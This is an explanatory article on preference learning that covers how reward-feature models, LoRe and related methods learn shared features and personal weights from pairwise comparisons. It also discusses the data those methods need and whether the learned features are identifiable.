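# Discovering the criteria behind human comparisons and letting users reweight them

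## What does it mean to find hidden criteria in people's choices?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning and statistics that estimates what people value from their choices. Much of the recent work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. This work uses comparisons, which are records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. A comparison doesn't include the person's reason, so it looks the same whether they picked a response because it was accurate or because it was kind.

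A criterion is a standard by which a person judges a response, such as accuracy or brevity. One family of methods is designed to recover people's criteria from their comparisons by finding a small number of features that account for the choices of many people at once. These methods then describe each person by one weight per feature, which shows how much the feature counts in that person's judgement and in which direction. Because the description is short, a person can in principle read and change it.

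### From comparisons to a score

Researchers ask for comparisons rather than scores partly because different people's scores are hard to reconcile. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. The site uses pairwise votes because a large crowd does not share one grading scale. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert adds that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't yet write the better one themselves.

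A reward model turns these votes into scores. Usually it is itself a language model, altered so that its last layer outputs a single number r for each response. The standard link between scores and votes is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The formula can be read as a model of a person who perceives the worth of each response with some random error and picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, this model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

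Training adjusts the reward model to make the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. Developers can then use the model's scores to improve a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model scores the chatbot's responses, and training shifts the chatbot towards responses that score well. Another method, best-of-n, saves the compute of this training by leaving the chatbot unchanged. It generates several responses to a prompt and delivers the one with the highest score. Both methods favor responses with whatever qualities raise the score. According to Lambert, that single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the design of the voting page.

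### Splitting the score into weighted features

To separate these ingredients, a model can compute several numbers for each response instead of one. Write φ(A) for the list of feature values of response A, and w for one person's weights. That person's reward is the weighted sum

r(A) = w·φ(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + …

The features are the same for everybody, and only the weights differ between people. Suppose the features are accuracy and warmth, and response A scores 2 points higher than response B on accuracy but 1 point lower on warmth. Three users with different weights can then disagree about which response is better.

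| Weights (accuracy, warmth) | Reward gap between A and B | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |

A weight can also be negative, if warmth irritates the user. The overall size of the weights affects how consistently the user chooses. A user with weights (2, 2) ranks all responses exactly as a user with weights (1, 1) does, but chooses A here with probability 0.88 instead of 0.73, because larger gaps between scores leave less room for chance. The assumption that people judge by adding up criteria at all is disputed.

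### What one averaged reward loses

Most reward models don't have separate weights for each person. Developers pool everyone's votes and fit one score. If the three users above vote equally often, A wins about 63% of the time, so the pooled model fits a score gap of about 0.52 and predicts 0.63 for each of them. Three people with the same mild preference for A would produce the same figure, so developers can't tell from the pooled votes whether people disagree or share a mild preference.

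*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this loss with a game in which a player picks a response before learning which user will receive it. With the three users above, the best such player always picks A and pleases the user 63% of the time. A player who sees the user first gives A to the first two users in the table and B to the last, and pleases the user 78% of the time. Seeing the user first can never lower the expected score. The paper's sharpest example is a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, where a system that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of its users unhappy.

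The pooled score also results from a voting rule that nobody chose. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, draw on earlier work to point out that standard Bradley-Terry training combines preferences across people's hidden circumstances by the Borda rule, which ranks an option by how often it beats the alternatives across all voters. This rule can serve a minority badly even when the minority's wishes are strong and consistent.

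The value of finding these criteria depends on how much people's tastes differ, and the usual evidence that they differ is weaker than it looks. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of only about 65% between annotators who judge the same pair of responses. But annotators with identical tastes would also agree about 65% of the time if each picked the better response 77% of the time and made independent, random errors otherwise. To distinguish differences in taste from noise, researchers need many choices from each person and a record of who made each one. Where people agree, separate weights don't help, and Barreto and colleagues show that a model that distinguishes between users may then need more data to perform as well as one that doesn't.

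### Finding, fitting and changing

Three tasks hide behind the phrase "learning what people want", and they call for different data.

Finding the features means working out φ without being told what it should contain. This requires comparisons from many people, each tagged with an anonymous identifier for the person who made it, because the features are inferred from patterns in how people's choices differ. Barreto and colleagues do this with what they call a reward-feature model, which learns shared features and personal weights together.

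Once the features are learned, they stay frozen, and the system estimates a new user's weights, w, from a few comparisons the user supplies. Barreto and colleagues call this adaptation. It is a small, well-understood statistical problem, and the user does not need to know what any feature stands for.

A user may be able to change the weights without making any comparisons. For example, a user with weights (1, 1) who decides that warmth deserves more can raise the second weight to 3, which lowers the probability of preferring A from 0.73 to 0.27. To make this change deliberately, the user has to know that the second weight applies to warmth. A system can predict someone's choices very well from features that no one can name, but then the user can't tell which weight to change. Conversely, clearly labelled criteria may predict choices poorly.

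### From shopping to driving to chatbots

Since before language models existed, economists and marketers have modelled the choices of shoppers and commuters as the result of a few unseen factors. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) gives each user and each item a short list of hidden numbers. An item's worth to a user is the sum of the item's numbers, each weighted by the user's corresponding number. The table of these worths, with a row per user and a column per item, has low rank, which means that a handful of factors generates the whole table. Without low rank or a similar restriction, the analyst could learn nothing about one user from another's choices. Negahban and colleagues suggest quality, price and aesthetics as examples of factors, but say plainly that the analyst does not know the real ones. If all users share the same list, this reduces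 to the Bradley-Terry model.

This version assigns its hidden numbers to the items in a fixed catalogue. A chatbot's response to a new prompt is not in any catalogue, so a function has to compute its features from the response itself.

Robotics researchers already worked with functions of that kind, but they wrote them by hand. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), a typical example, assumes a set of features that people can interpret and learns only the weights, from comparisons and from questions about which feature matters. The weakness of this approach is that the designer may leave something out. In an earlier driving study with hand-coded features, the fitted rewards were much the same for all participants, which may reflect the choice of features more than any similarity among the drivers.

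Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, therefore used data to learn what the designer had missed. They kept four hand-coded features of a simulated car's path (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading, avoiding collisions) and added one more, which a small neural network learned from the driver's own comparisons. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of paths to fit the model and another 75 to test it. The extra feature improved the prediction of test choices by 2% to 21% for every driver except the one whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best. The study is small and the simulation is simple, but it makes sense that the gain is largest where the designer's list fits the person worst.

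However, Katz and colleagues trained a separate network for each driver, so the learned features were specific to that driver. The reward-feature model combines the two lines of work. A language model computes the features from the text, as a robot's feature functions compute theirs from a path. All users share these features, as shoppers share the hidden factors of a catalogue.

### A learned feature is not yet a criterion

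Barreto and colleagues write that each dimension of φ "can be interpreted as a criterion" that people use, but nothing in the training enforces this. A criterion belongs to a person, who could in principle state it and apply it to a new case, while a learned feature is a number that a model computes because it helps to predict votes. The example above uses the names "accuracy" and "warmth" for convenience. A real model would output φ₁ and φ₂, and someone would have to find out what they measure.

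The driving study shows that a learned feature can capture more than its name suggests. For one driver, the feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road, so "heading" seems like a fair name for it. But the network took four inputs, and Katz and colleagues could plot it only in slices, with the other inputs held fixed. They also found that a second learned feature added little, because a single one was complex enough to capture many aspects of driving. A driver who increased its weight believing it governed heading would have changed other things as well.

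People's own accounts of their criteria are not a reliable standard either. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants how important qualities such as factuality and fluency were to them. Participants then talked with chatbots and reported how far the same qualities explained their choice of a response. These explanations correlated only weakly with the importance participants had stated beforehand. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the particular conversations, models and task design account for part of the mismatch. Even so, a learned feature may match a user's choices without matching their survey answers.

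### The datasets that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets, which differ in who made the judgments and whether one person's choices can be separated from everyone else's.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains about 64,000 instructions with four responses each. The language model GPT-4, rather than people, scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Researchers who want individual users in this dataset therefore have to simulate them, as Barreto and colleagues did by relabelling it with artificial raters.

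Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), from Pitis and colleagues, is a fully synthetic dataset. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two responses depends entirely on a stated criterion. For example, of two essays on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one is better for a reader who wants nutrition and history, and the other for a reader who wants economics. GPT-4 Turbo picked the intended response 50% of the time without the criterion and 90% of the time with it. People who checked 100 samples agreed with the labels 97% of the time, but Pitis and colleagues had deliberately made the cases easy.

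The LMArena votes come from the website that Chiang and colleagues describe, formerly called Chatbot Arena and now Arena. Visitors type any prompt they like, read two anonymous answers and vote. The site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and more than 3 million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Its operators use Bradley-Terry to give each model a single score and rank the models. The version of the data that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analyses does not identify voters, so it cannot be used to fit an individual's weights.

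PRISM identifies its raters by pseudonym and includes a profile of each one. In its 8,011 conversations, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated each response. However, the median participant supplied only 19 comparisons.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a median of 67 per annotator and a written explanation for 44% of the choices. Language models tend to give similar answers by default, and if two responses are equally warm, choosing between them doesn't show how much the annotator values warmth. Zhang and colleagues therefore prompted a model to write sets of responses that reflect diverse values.

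## How can features and personal weights be learned together?

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues starts with neither the features nor the weights and learns both at once from comparisons labelled with rater identifiers. If the features were known, finding each rater's weights would be a routine regression, and if the weights were known, a network could learn the features by ordinary supervised training.

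### Training on labelled comparisons

A language model that reads the prompt and the response computes the features. Barreto and colleagues used Gemma 1.1 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and replaced its final layer with d outputs, which are the feature values. In most of their comparisons with other methods, d is 32. Each rater h also gets a list of d weights, w_h. The probability that rater h prefers A to B is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to that rater's own reward:

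P(h prefers A to B) = σ(w_h·(φ(A) − φ(B)))

As with an ordinary reward model, training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood, but here it adjusts the network and the weights together. This amounts to minimising the loss

L = −Σ log σ(w_h·(φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)))

where the sum runs over every comparison by every rater. (The formula printed in the paper lacks σ, but its derivation from Bradley-Terry requires it.)

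Training reduces this loss in many small steps. If the model gives probability p to the choice a rater made, a step moves the rater's weights w_h in proportion to (1 − p)(φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)). It also moves the features of the chosen response in the direction (1 − p)w_h and those of the rejected response in the opposite direction. These changes are small when the model already gives the rater's choice a high probability. In the example of accuracy and warmth, the user with weights (1, 1) picks response A with probability 0.73. If that user does pick A, the weights move in proportion to 0.27 × (2, −1), which raises the weight on accuracy and lowers the weight on warmth.

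The identifiers matter most where people disagree. Suppose a rater with weights w prefers response A to response B, and a rater with weights −w prefers B to A. In a pooled model, their votes push A's score in opposite directions and cancel out. In the reward-feature model, the vote for A pushes A's features in the direction w. The vote for B pushes A's features away from −w, which is also the direction w. Both votes therefore help the model learn what the two raters disagree about.

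The designer still has to choose the number of features, d. If d is too small, the model can't represent the differences between raters. If d is too large and the network is big enough, the model can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, and then nothing it has learned carries over to new people. Barreto and colleagues want features that many raters share, because these are likely to describe people outside the training data.

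### Fitting a new user

During adaptation the features stay frozen, so the feature differences in the loss are fixed numbers and only the new user's d weights can change. Fitting those weights is logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

Logistic regression is a convex problem, so the loss, plotted against the weights, is shaped like a single bowl. The loss for one comparison is log(1 + e^(−t)), where t is a weighted sum of the feature differences. This curve bends upwards everywhere, and adding up such curves keeps the bowl shape. A fitting procedure that keeps going downhill therefore can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and its starting point matters little if there is a single lowest point. Joint training has no such guarantee, because the features and weights multiply each other. For example, reversing the sign of a feature and of everyone's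 weight on it changes no prediction, so equally good solutions lie in different places.

This reliability is valuable when a user has supplied only a few comparisons, because none can be spared to check for a bad fit. Learning 32 weights per user also takes very little computation or storage. Barreto and colleagues point out that adjusting all 2 billion parameters of Gemma separately for each of 500 users would be infeasible.

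However, even when the problem is convex, there can be too little data to determine the weights. With 10 comparisons and 32 weights, many sets of weights will usually predict all 10 choices correctly. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, and there is no finite best answer. The user's final weights depend on when the fitting stops, or on a penalty for large weights if the designer adds one. Barreto and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of small steps, about 384 per user.

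They also expect the weighted sum to make the model easier to interpret and extend. A developer could add a hand-written feature for safety or factuality next to the learned ones, and the fitting would work as before. They did not test either advantage.

### More raters or more comparisons from each?

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 comparisons. They could ask 100 people for 100 comparisons each or 10,000 people for one each. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that favours the larger crowd. It limits how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. For m raters with n comparisons each, and a loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

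gap ≤ (1/(3m)) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V_between measures how much people's average losses differ. Only V_within is divided by n. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters therefore averages out the variation within each person, but it doesn't make those raters more representative of everyone else, so an error floor remains even with unlimited comparisons per rater. Adding raters shrinks both parts, and for large m the bound falls in proportion to 1/√m.

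The table works this out for δ = 0.05, with V_within = 0.04 and V_between = 0.01. These two variances are invented for illustration.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Going from 100 comparisons per rater to infinitely many barely lowers the bound, but spreading the same 10,000 comparisons over 10,000 raters cuts it by a factor of about seven. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is always lowest with one comparison per rater.

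The formula above applies only to a model chosen before anyone looks at the data. For a trained model, Barreto and colleagues prove a version with an extra term for how many different models the training could have produced. The term depends on that number only through its logarithm, but their general estimate of the logarithm grows with the product of the numbers of users, prompts and response pairs, which is enormous for a language model. The bound therefore indicates which kind of data helps, but developers can't use it to work out how many raters to hire.

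The theory also leaves out some of the data needed when training uses one comparison per rater. A single comparison can't determine 32 weights. To apply the bound to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as a step inside the model, which draws a fresh batch of comparisons from each user whenever it makes a prediction. The n in the formula doesn't include those comparisons.

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyse a closely related model and derive an upper limit on the error for one person. One part of this limit shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows and the shared features become better known. Another part shrinks only with more comparisons from that person. They also prove that this second kind of error is unavoidable. With k features and n comparisons from a person, no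 method can guarantee that a chatbot tuned to that person falls short of the best possible one by less than an amount proportional to √(k/n). Halving this shortfall takes four times as many comparisons from that person.

Together, the two analyses imply that a developer needs data from many people to find features that hold for the population, and enough comparisons from each person to estimate that person's weights. Existing datasets have few comparisons per person. The median PRISM participant provided 19, fewer than the 32 weights in the standard version of the reward-feature model.

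### Tests with synthetic users

Barreto and colleagues added synthetic users to UltraFeedback, which let them control how much users disagree. They used 60,829 pairs of responses for training and 985 for testing, and computed 13 properties of each response. Some are superficial, such as length, average word length and the share of characters that are vowels. Others are the shares of adjectives, adverbs, verbs and nouns, and a few depend on meaning, such as the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each synthetic user either likes or dislikes each property, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. A user always picks the response with the higher total.

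In the standard setting, 60 such raters labelled the training data, and each liked any given property with probability 0.7. The researchers did not give the model the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features from the raters' choices. They then drew 500 new users, fitted each user's weights from a few comparisons, and measured held-out accuracy, the share of test comparisons that the model predicts correctly. An ordinary reward model, which uses the same scores for every user, reached 62.6%.

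| Comparisons from the new user | Held-out accuracy of the reward-feature model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With 10 comparisons, the personal model beats the ordinary one by about 8 percentage points. With five or fewer it does worse, so such a system should start from the average user's reward and personalise later. The result for 30 comparisons is uncertain because its 99% confidence interval extends 7.9 points either way and overlaps with the result for 10.

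Accuracy also rose as Barreto and colleagues increased the number of training raters from 20 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons per rater roughly constant, which is consistent with the bound. When they made users' tastes more varied, the ordinary model became less accurate, but the reward-feature model lost almost no accuracy as long as it had at least 32 features. The model therefore needed more features than the 13 properties that generated all the choices.

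These users judge by a weighted sum, as the model assumes, and never make mistakes, which may not be true of people. A perfect model would therefore score 100%, but even with 90 comparisons the reward-feature model gets about a fifth of the choices wrong. Training also used about 3,200 labels from each of the 60 raters, or 192,000 in all, which may be more than people would provide. The experiment shows that the method can recover useful features when its assumptions are true and data is plentiful.

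### What the alternatives achieved

Barreto and colleagues tested whether the rater identifiers matter or whether any good set of features would work as well. They took the ordinary reward model, froze everything except its last layer, and refitted that layer for each new user from 10 comparisons. This reached 62.9%, practically the same as no personalisation. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters can't capture how the raters differ. That is plausible, since training on pooled votes does little to preserve information about qualities that some people like and others dislike. But the refitted layer has 1,024 weights per user, compared with 32 in the reward-feature model, and 10 comparisons are far too few to fit that many well. The result may be due as much to the number of weights as to the quality of the features.

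They also tried predicting choices without any fitting. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, large language models from Google and OpenAI, 10 of a user's earlier choices in the prompt and asked them to predict the next one. Both performed at about chance. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the examples and picked the answer they rated as better, a rating that has little to do with the number of adverbs or vowels. In a follow-up that supports this, they simulated a user who cares only about helpfulness as scored by GPT-4. Gemini predicted this user's choices correctly 63.4% of the time without any examples and 62.0% with 10.

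The prompt may have contributed to the failure. Its instructions were to judge quality impartially and be "as objective as possible", but the task was to predict one user's taste. Both models date from 2024, and a newer model prompted to predict that taste could do better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against learning from examples in the prompt.

The reward-feature model only matched variational preference learning, a specialised method that uses a network to turn a user's earlier choices into a short code and then computes rewards from the code and the response. Its developers reported a score of 61.49% on a version of UltraFeedback with four simulated raters, each judging by a single quality such as honesty. The reward-feature model scored 61.61% under a similar but not identical procedure. Both scores are for new comparisons from raters the models had already trained on,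 so they don't show how well either method handles new users.

### Choosing responses, and reward models in place of people

A reward model can predict choices well on its test data but still pick bad responses when it has many to choose from. Barreto and colleagues therefore ran a best-of-n test. Two larger Gemma models wrote 20 responses each to every test prompt. The ordinary reward model and the reward-feature model, fitted to each user from 30 comparisons, each selected the highest-scoring response from up to 40 candidates. Because the users were synthetic, the researchers could compute which pick each user would prefer. Users preferred the reward-feature model's picks more often, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates. The candidates came from different language models than the training responses, so the learned features worked on responses from at least these new sources.

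Another experiment used existing reward models as stand-ins for users, to get closer to real taste. These models were trained on human preferences, so each reflects the average opinion of some group of people. Eight of them judged the UltraFeedback dataset, and ten judged another, PersonalLLM. In each round, all but one of the stand-ins acted as raters for training, and the remaining one acted as the new user, with 50 comparisons for fitting. In most cases the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the ordinary reward model and the version with a refitted last layer.

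Since the stand-ins usually agreed, the researchers removed every example on which two or fewer disagreed with the majority. With eight stand-ins, this leaves only splits of 5 to 3 and 4 to 4. The test therefore measures the gain from personalisation on contested cases, and the gain over all cases would be smaller. Barreto and colleagues conjecture that the advantage would grow with real individuals, whose preferences are less averaged than those of a reward model. The advantage could also shrink, because people are less consistent than a reward model, which gives the same answer every time.

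No individual person took part in any of these experiments. The model that computed the features was small when it came out in 2024 and is far behind current models, so the accuracies are weak evidence of what a current system would reach.

### LoRe: weights that sum to one

Other groups arrived at nearly the same design at the same time. PReF adds a method for choosing which questions to ask a new user. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modelling, also learns shared features and personal weights together, then freezes the features and fits a new user's weights.

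LoRe differs in how much it trains. Bose and colleagues describe several options, but in their experiments they keep an existing reward model frozen and use the 4,096 numbers it computes for each response just before its final score. LoRe learns only a linear map from these numbers to the features. For 10 features, this map has about 41,000 parameters, compared with 2 billion in the Gemma model. Training therefore takes little compute, but a feature can only be a combination of numbers the frozen model already computes. LoRe also averages the loss within each user before summing across users, so that users with many ratings don't dominate.

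LoRe is also distinctive in requiring each user's weights to be nonnegative and sum to one. This makes the weights easy to read as percentages. But if warmth is a feature, LoRe can represent a user who is irritated by it, rather than just indifferent to it, only if another feature rewards the lack of warmth.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect with synthetic users who have opposite tastes. With one feature, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices, about chance, while a model that allows negative weights predicted 89.0%. With two features, LoRe reached 88.8%, because one feature could reward what the other penalised.

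If d features with unrestricted weights can describe a group of users, d + 1 features with weights that sum to one can describe them equally well. The restriction does change what a feature means. In the reward-feature model, a feature is like a quality that people can like or dislike. In LoRe, each feature is a complete reward function, which amounts to the taste of one extreme imaginary user, and every real user is a blend of these imaginary users. Someone who reads "60% feature 3" learns which imaginary user they resemble but still has to find out what that imaginary user likes.

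Unlike Barreto and colleagues, Bose and colleagues tested their method, LoRe, on comparisons by real people. They used 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and 1,286 PRISM participants who averaged fewer than four training comparisons each. They report that LoRe beat every alternative. These figures are not settled, because Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce the published accuracies and, after writing to LoRe's developers, attribute those accuracies partly to a bug in the data preparation.

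### Park and colleagues: a non-linear map on top of a pretrained model

Park and colleagues' model came out a year before the other two. It takes the numbers that a pretrained language model computes for a response and applies a further function, which may be a neural network, to turn them into a short list of k features. Each person's reward is again a weighted sum of these features, and the weights can be positive or negative. Training fits the function and the weights together, using everyone's comparisons at once.

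Sharing the function across users greatly reduces the data needed. Suppose the pretrained model supplies 4,096 numbers and there are 1,000 users. Fitting each user separately would take about 4.1 million weights. A shared linear map to 32 features reduces the total to about 163,000, with only 32 specific to each user. Park and colleagues show that sharing also reduces the number of comparisons required, but only if people's tastes are diverse enough for their weights to vary in all k directions. If everyone in the training data gave humour the same weight, for example, the comparisons would do little to help the model separate humour from the other features. Even with diverse users, the theory recovers the features only up to a rotation.

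Barreto and colleagues tested a version of this design with synthetic users. It reached 55.4% with three hidden layers and 52.4% with five, both below the ordinary reward model. Using 100 comparisons per user instead of 10 raised this only to about 57%. But this version learned the extra layers and the new users' weights together from the new users' few comparisons. Park and colleagues also give a procedure for new users that freezes the shared function and fits only the weights, as the reward-feature model does. The poor result is evidence against learning features from very little data, but it doesn't show that the non-linear function caused it.

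Park and colleagues tested personal weights on the five most active workers from the same collection of Reddit summaries, with 5,373 training comparisons each, using the language models GPT-J 6B and LLaMA3 8B. Personal weights worked less well when the team froze the whole language model and trained only a final linear layer than when they also trained the upper 30% of the layers. With LLaMA3 8B, the version with trainable upper layers predicted the workers' choices significantly better than a single shared reward model. This suggests that a linear map on a frozen model, which is LoRe's approach, can miss some of what distinguishes people. But the evidence comes from five people, each of whom supplied more than 280 times as many comparisons as the median PRISM participant.

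## Do comparisons determine what each feature is?

The example of accuracy and warmth assumes that training produces a separate feature for each, so that a user can raise one without changing the other. Comparisons don't guarantee this. In the plain reward-feature model, which doesn't restrict the features or the weights, infinitely many sets of features explain the same choices equally well, and most of them mix the criteria together. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. A user's total reward is identifiable, apart from a constant for each prompt, but the individual features are not.

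### Different features, same predictions

Let M be any invertible matrix, which is a reversible recipe for mixing d numbers. Replace the features φ with Mφ, and replace every user's weights w with M⁻ᵀw, where M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of M. As Eldagla and colleagues show for reward models, the two changes cancel out in every user's reward:

(M⁻ᵀw)·(Mφ) = wᵀM⁻¹Mφ = w·φ

For example, M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] replaces accuracy with accuracy plus warmth and leaves warmth unchanged. If response A scores 2 higher than response B on accuracy and 1 lower on warmth, M changes the feature difference from (2, −1) to (1, −1).

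| Original weights | Original reward gap | New weights | New reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | (1, −1) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | −1 |

Every score gap is the same in both versions, so no comparison could favour one over the other. But the controls have different effects. If the first user raises the first weight by 2 to make accuracy count for more, the gap grows from 1 to 5 in the original version but only to 3 in the new one. This is because the new version's control also makes warmth count for more, and A does worse on warmth.

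The weights also become harder to interpret, even for the feature that kept its meaning. The user who ignores warmth now has a weight of −1 on it, which cancels the warmth in the first feature. The user who values accuracy and warmth equally has a weight of 0 on warmth. Someone who doesn't know what the first feature contains would conclude that one user dislikes warmth and the other doesn't care about it.

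The simplest choice of M only reverses a feature's sign. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies a model that learns one shared reward and a trust weight for each expert. The weight is negative for experts who consistently prefer the worse option. Reversing the signs of the reward and all the trust weights fits the data equally well, but swaps which experts count as reliable and which as contrary. The reward's starting values determine which of the two solutions training reaches.

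Enough comparisons still determine each user's total reward and the span of the features, which is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights can produce. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove a result of this kind for models that share features across many tasks. If each user counts as a task, the result requires both the diversity of weights that Park and colleagues' theory needs and feature differences that vary in all d directions.

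The span is enough for adaptation, which only has to find a new user's total reward, but not for a user who wants to edit one weight. Lachapelle and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood arrives at the same predictions from mixed and unmixed features, so held-out accuracy can't reveal the problem. Eldagla and colleagues say that a suitable M can give a feature any degree of similarity to a named concept without changing a prediction, so they interpret only each user's total reward and the reward that the whole population shares.

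### A theorem for several objectives

Asking people for more than a choice between A and B might help. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert choose among four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. The options are courses of action, such as a faster drive and a safer one, and each has one utility per objective. In their model, the odds of preferring one option over the other depend on the sum of the utility differences, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as the standard deviation of those differences grows.

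The paper's theorem describes what unlimited answers from one expert would reveal. It assumes that the expert follows this model, that the analyst knows the number of objectives, and that each utility is a weighted sum of features the analyst knows. With k known features, the comparisons must also include at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences (528 for 32 features), and some difference must occur at two different sizes.

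Under these assumptions, the answers determine the sum of the utilities exactly. Any change that preserves both the sum and the spread leaves the answers the same, so whether they determine the individual objectives depends on how many objectives there are. With two objectives, the sum fixes their average and the spread fixes how far the two values lie on either side of it. Only the order of the objectives remains undetermined. With three objectives, the deviations from the average lie in a plane, and rotating them in that plane by any angle preserves both the sum and the spread. For example, a half-turn changes the utility differences (3, 0, 0) into (−1, 2, 2). Both sets add up to 3 and have the same standard deviation, but the first option is better on objective 1 in one set and worse in the other.

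Even with only two objectives, the analyst can recover them unmixed only if they know how readily conflict between the objectives makes the expert answer "incomparable". The data can't separate this sensitivity from the size of the conflict. For example, if the true objectives are accuracy and warmth, and the analyst assumes twice the true sensitivity, the first learned objective is 0.75 × accuracy + 0.25 × warmth.

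Drago and colleagues show that a system can still make good decisions with the wrong objectives. A policy that is best when the learned objectives count equally is also best when the true objectives count equally. If the weights are only slightly unequal, the resulting policy is still Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy improves one true objective without worsening another. But the user may get a different trade-off from the one they asked for. After the half-turn, a user who raises the weight on learned objective 1 from 1/3 to 1/2, and lowers the other two to 1/4 each, lowers the weight on true objective 1 from 1/3 to 1/6.

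The theorem concerns a single expert, while the reward-feature model relies on differences between people, so the theorem doesn't directly limit what can be learned from a population's comparisons. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four possible answers can identify only a limited number of objectives.

### Assumptions that rule out mixtures

To single out individual features, a method has to add an assumption that excludes most choices of M. The table compares four candidates.

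| Assumption | What it leaves open | When it gives a unique answer |
|---|---|---|
| Features at right angles, in order of variance | The sign of each feature | No two features have the same variance |
| Nonnegative weights that sum to one | Infinitely many mixtures | Only with a further requirement on the features |
| Few nonzero weights per user | The order, sign and scale of the features | Users care about varied subsets of features |
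| Labels for named concepts | Nothing, for a feature with suitable labels | The concept lies within the span of the features |

### Right angles: Decomposed Reward Models

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) require features to be at right angles to each other. They use principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. They call the resulting features Decomposed Reward Models.

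The method needs no rater identifiers. A frozen language model or reward model turns each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, Luo and colleagues subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's and run the analysis on these differences. This produces 2,048 directions for a model based on Gemma 2B and 4,096 for one based on Llama 3 8B. A response's score on each direction is how far its embedding points that way. For their experiments, Luo and colleagues keep the 100 directions with the most variance. To adapt to a new user, the method gives each direction a positive weight, which is larger if the direction alone predicts that user's choices well.

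The tests treat each category of comparisons as a user. They use five categories from RPR, the synthetic dataset in which a stated criterion decides the better response, and the method is given five comparisons from each. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five categories. It has two figures for random directions because these were drawn in two ways.

| Frozen model | One trained reward | 100 random directions | 100 principal components |
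|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | 71.4% | 77.1%, 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 84.4% | 82.3%, 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat model | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

The principal components did best with all three models. With Gemma 2B, however, they improved on the single reward by 18.6 points, and the better set of random directions improved on it by 13.4. Random directions are unlikely to represent criteria, so good adaptation is weak evidence that the features do. The principal components' advantage over random directions may come from the space that the 100 components span rather than from the individual axes. Rotating the components within that space would test this.

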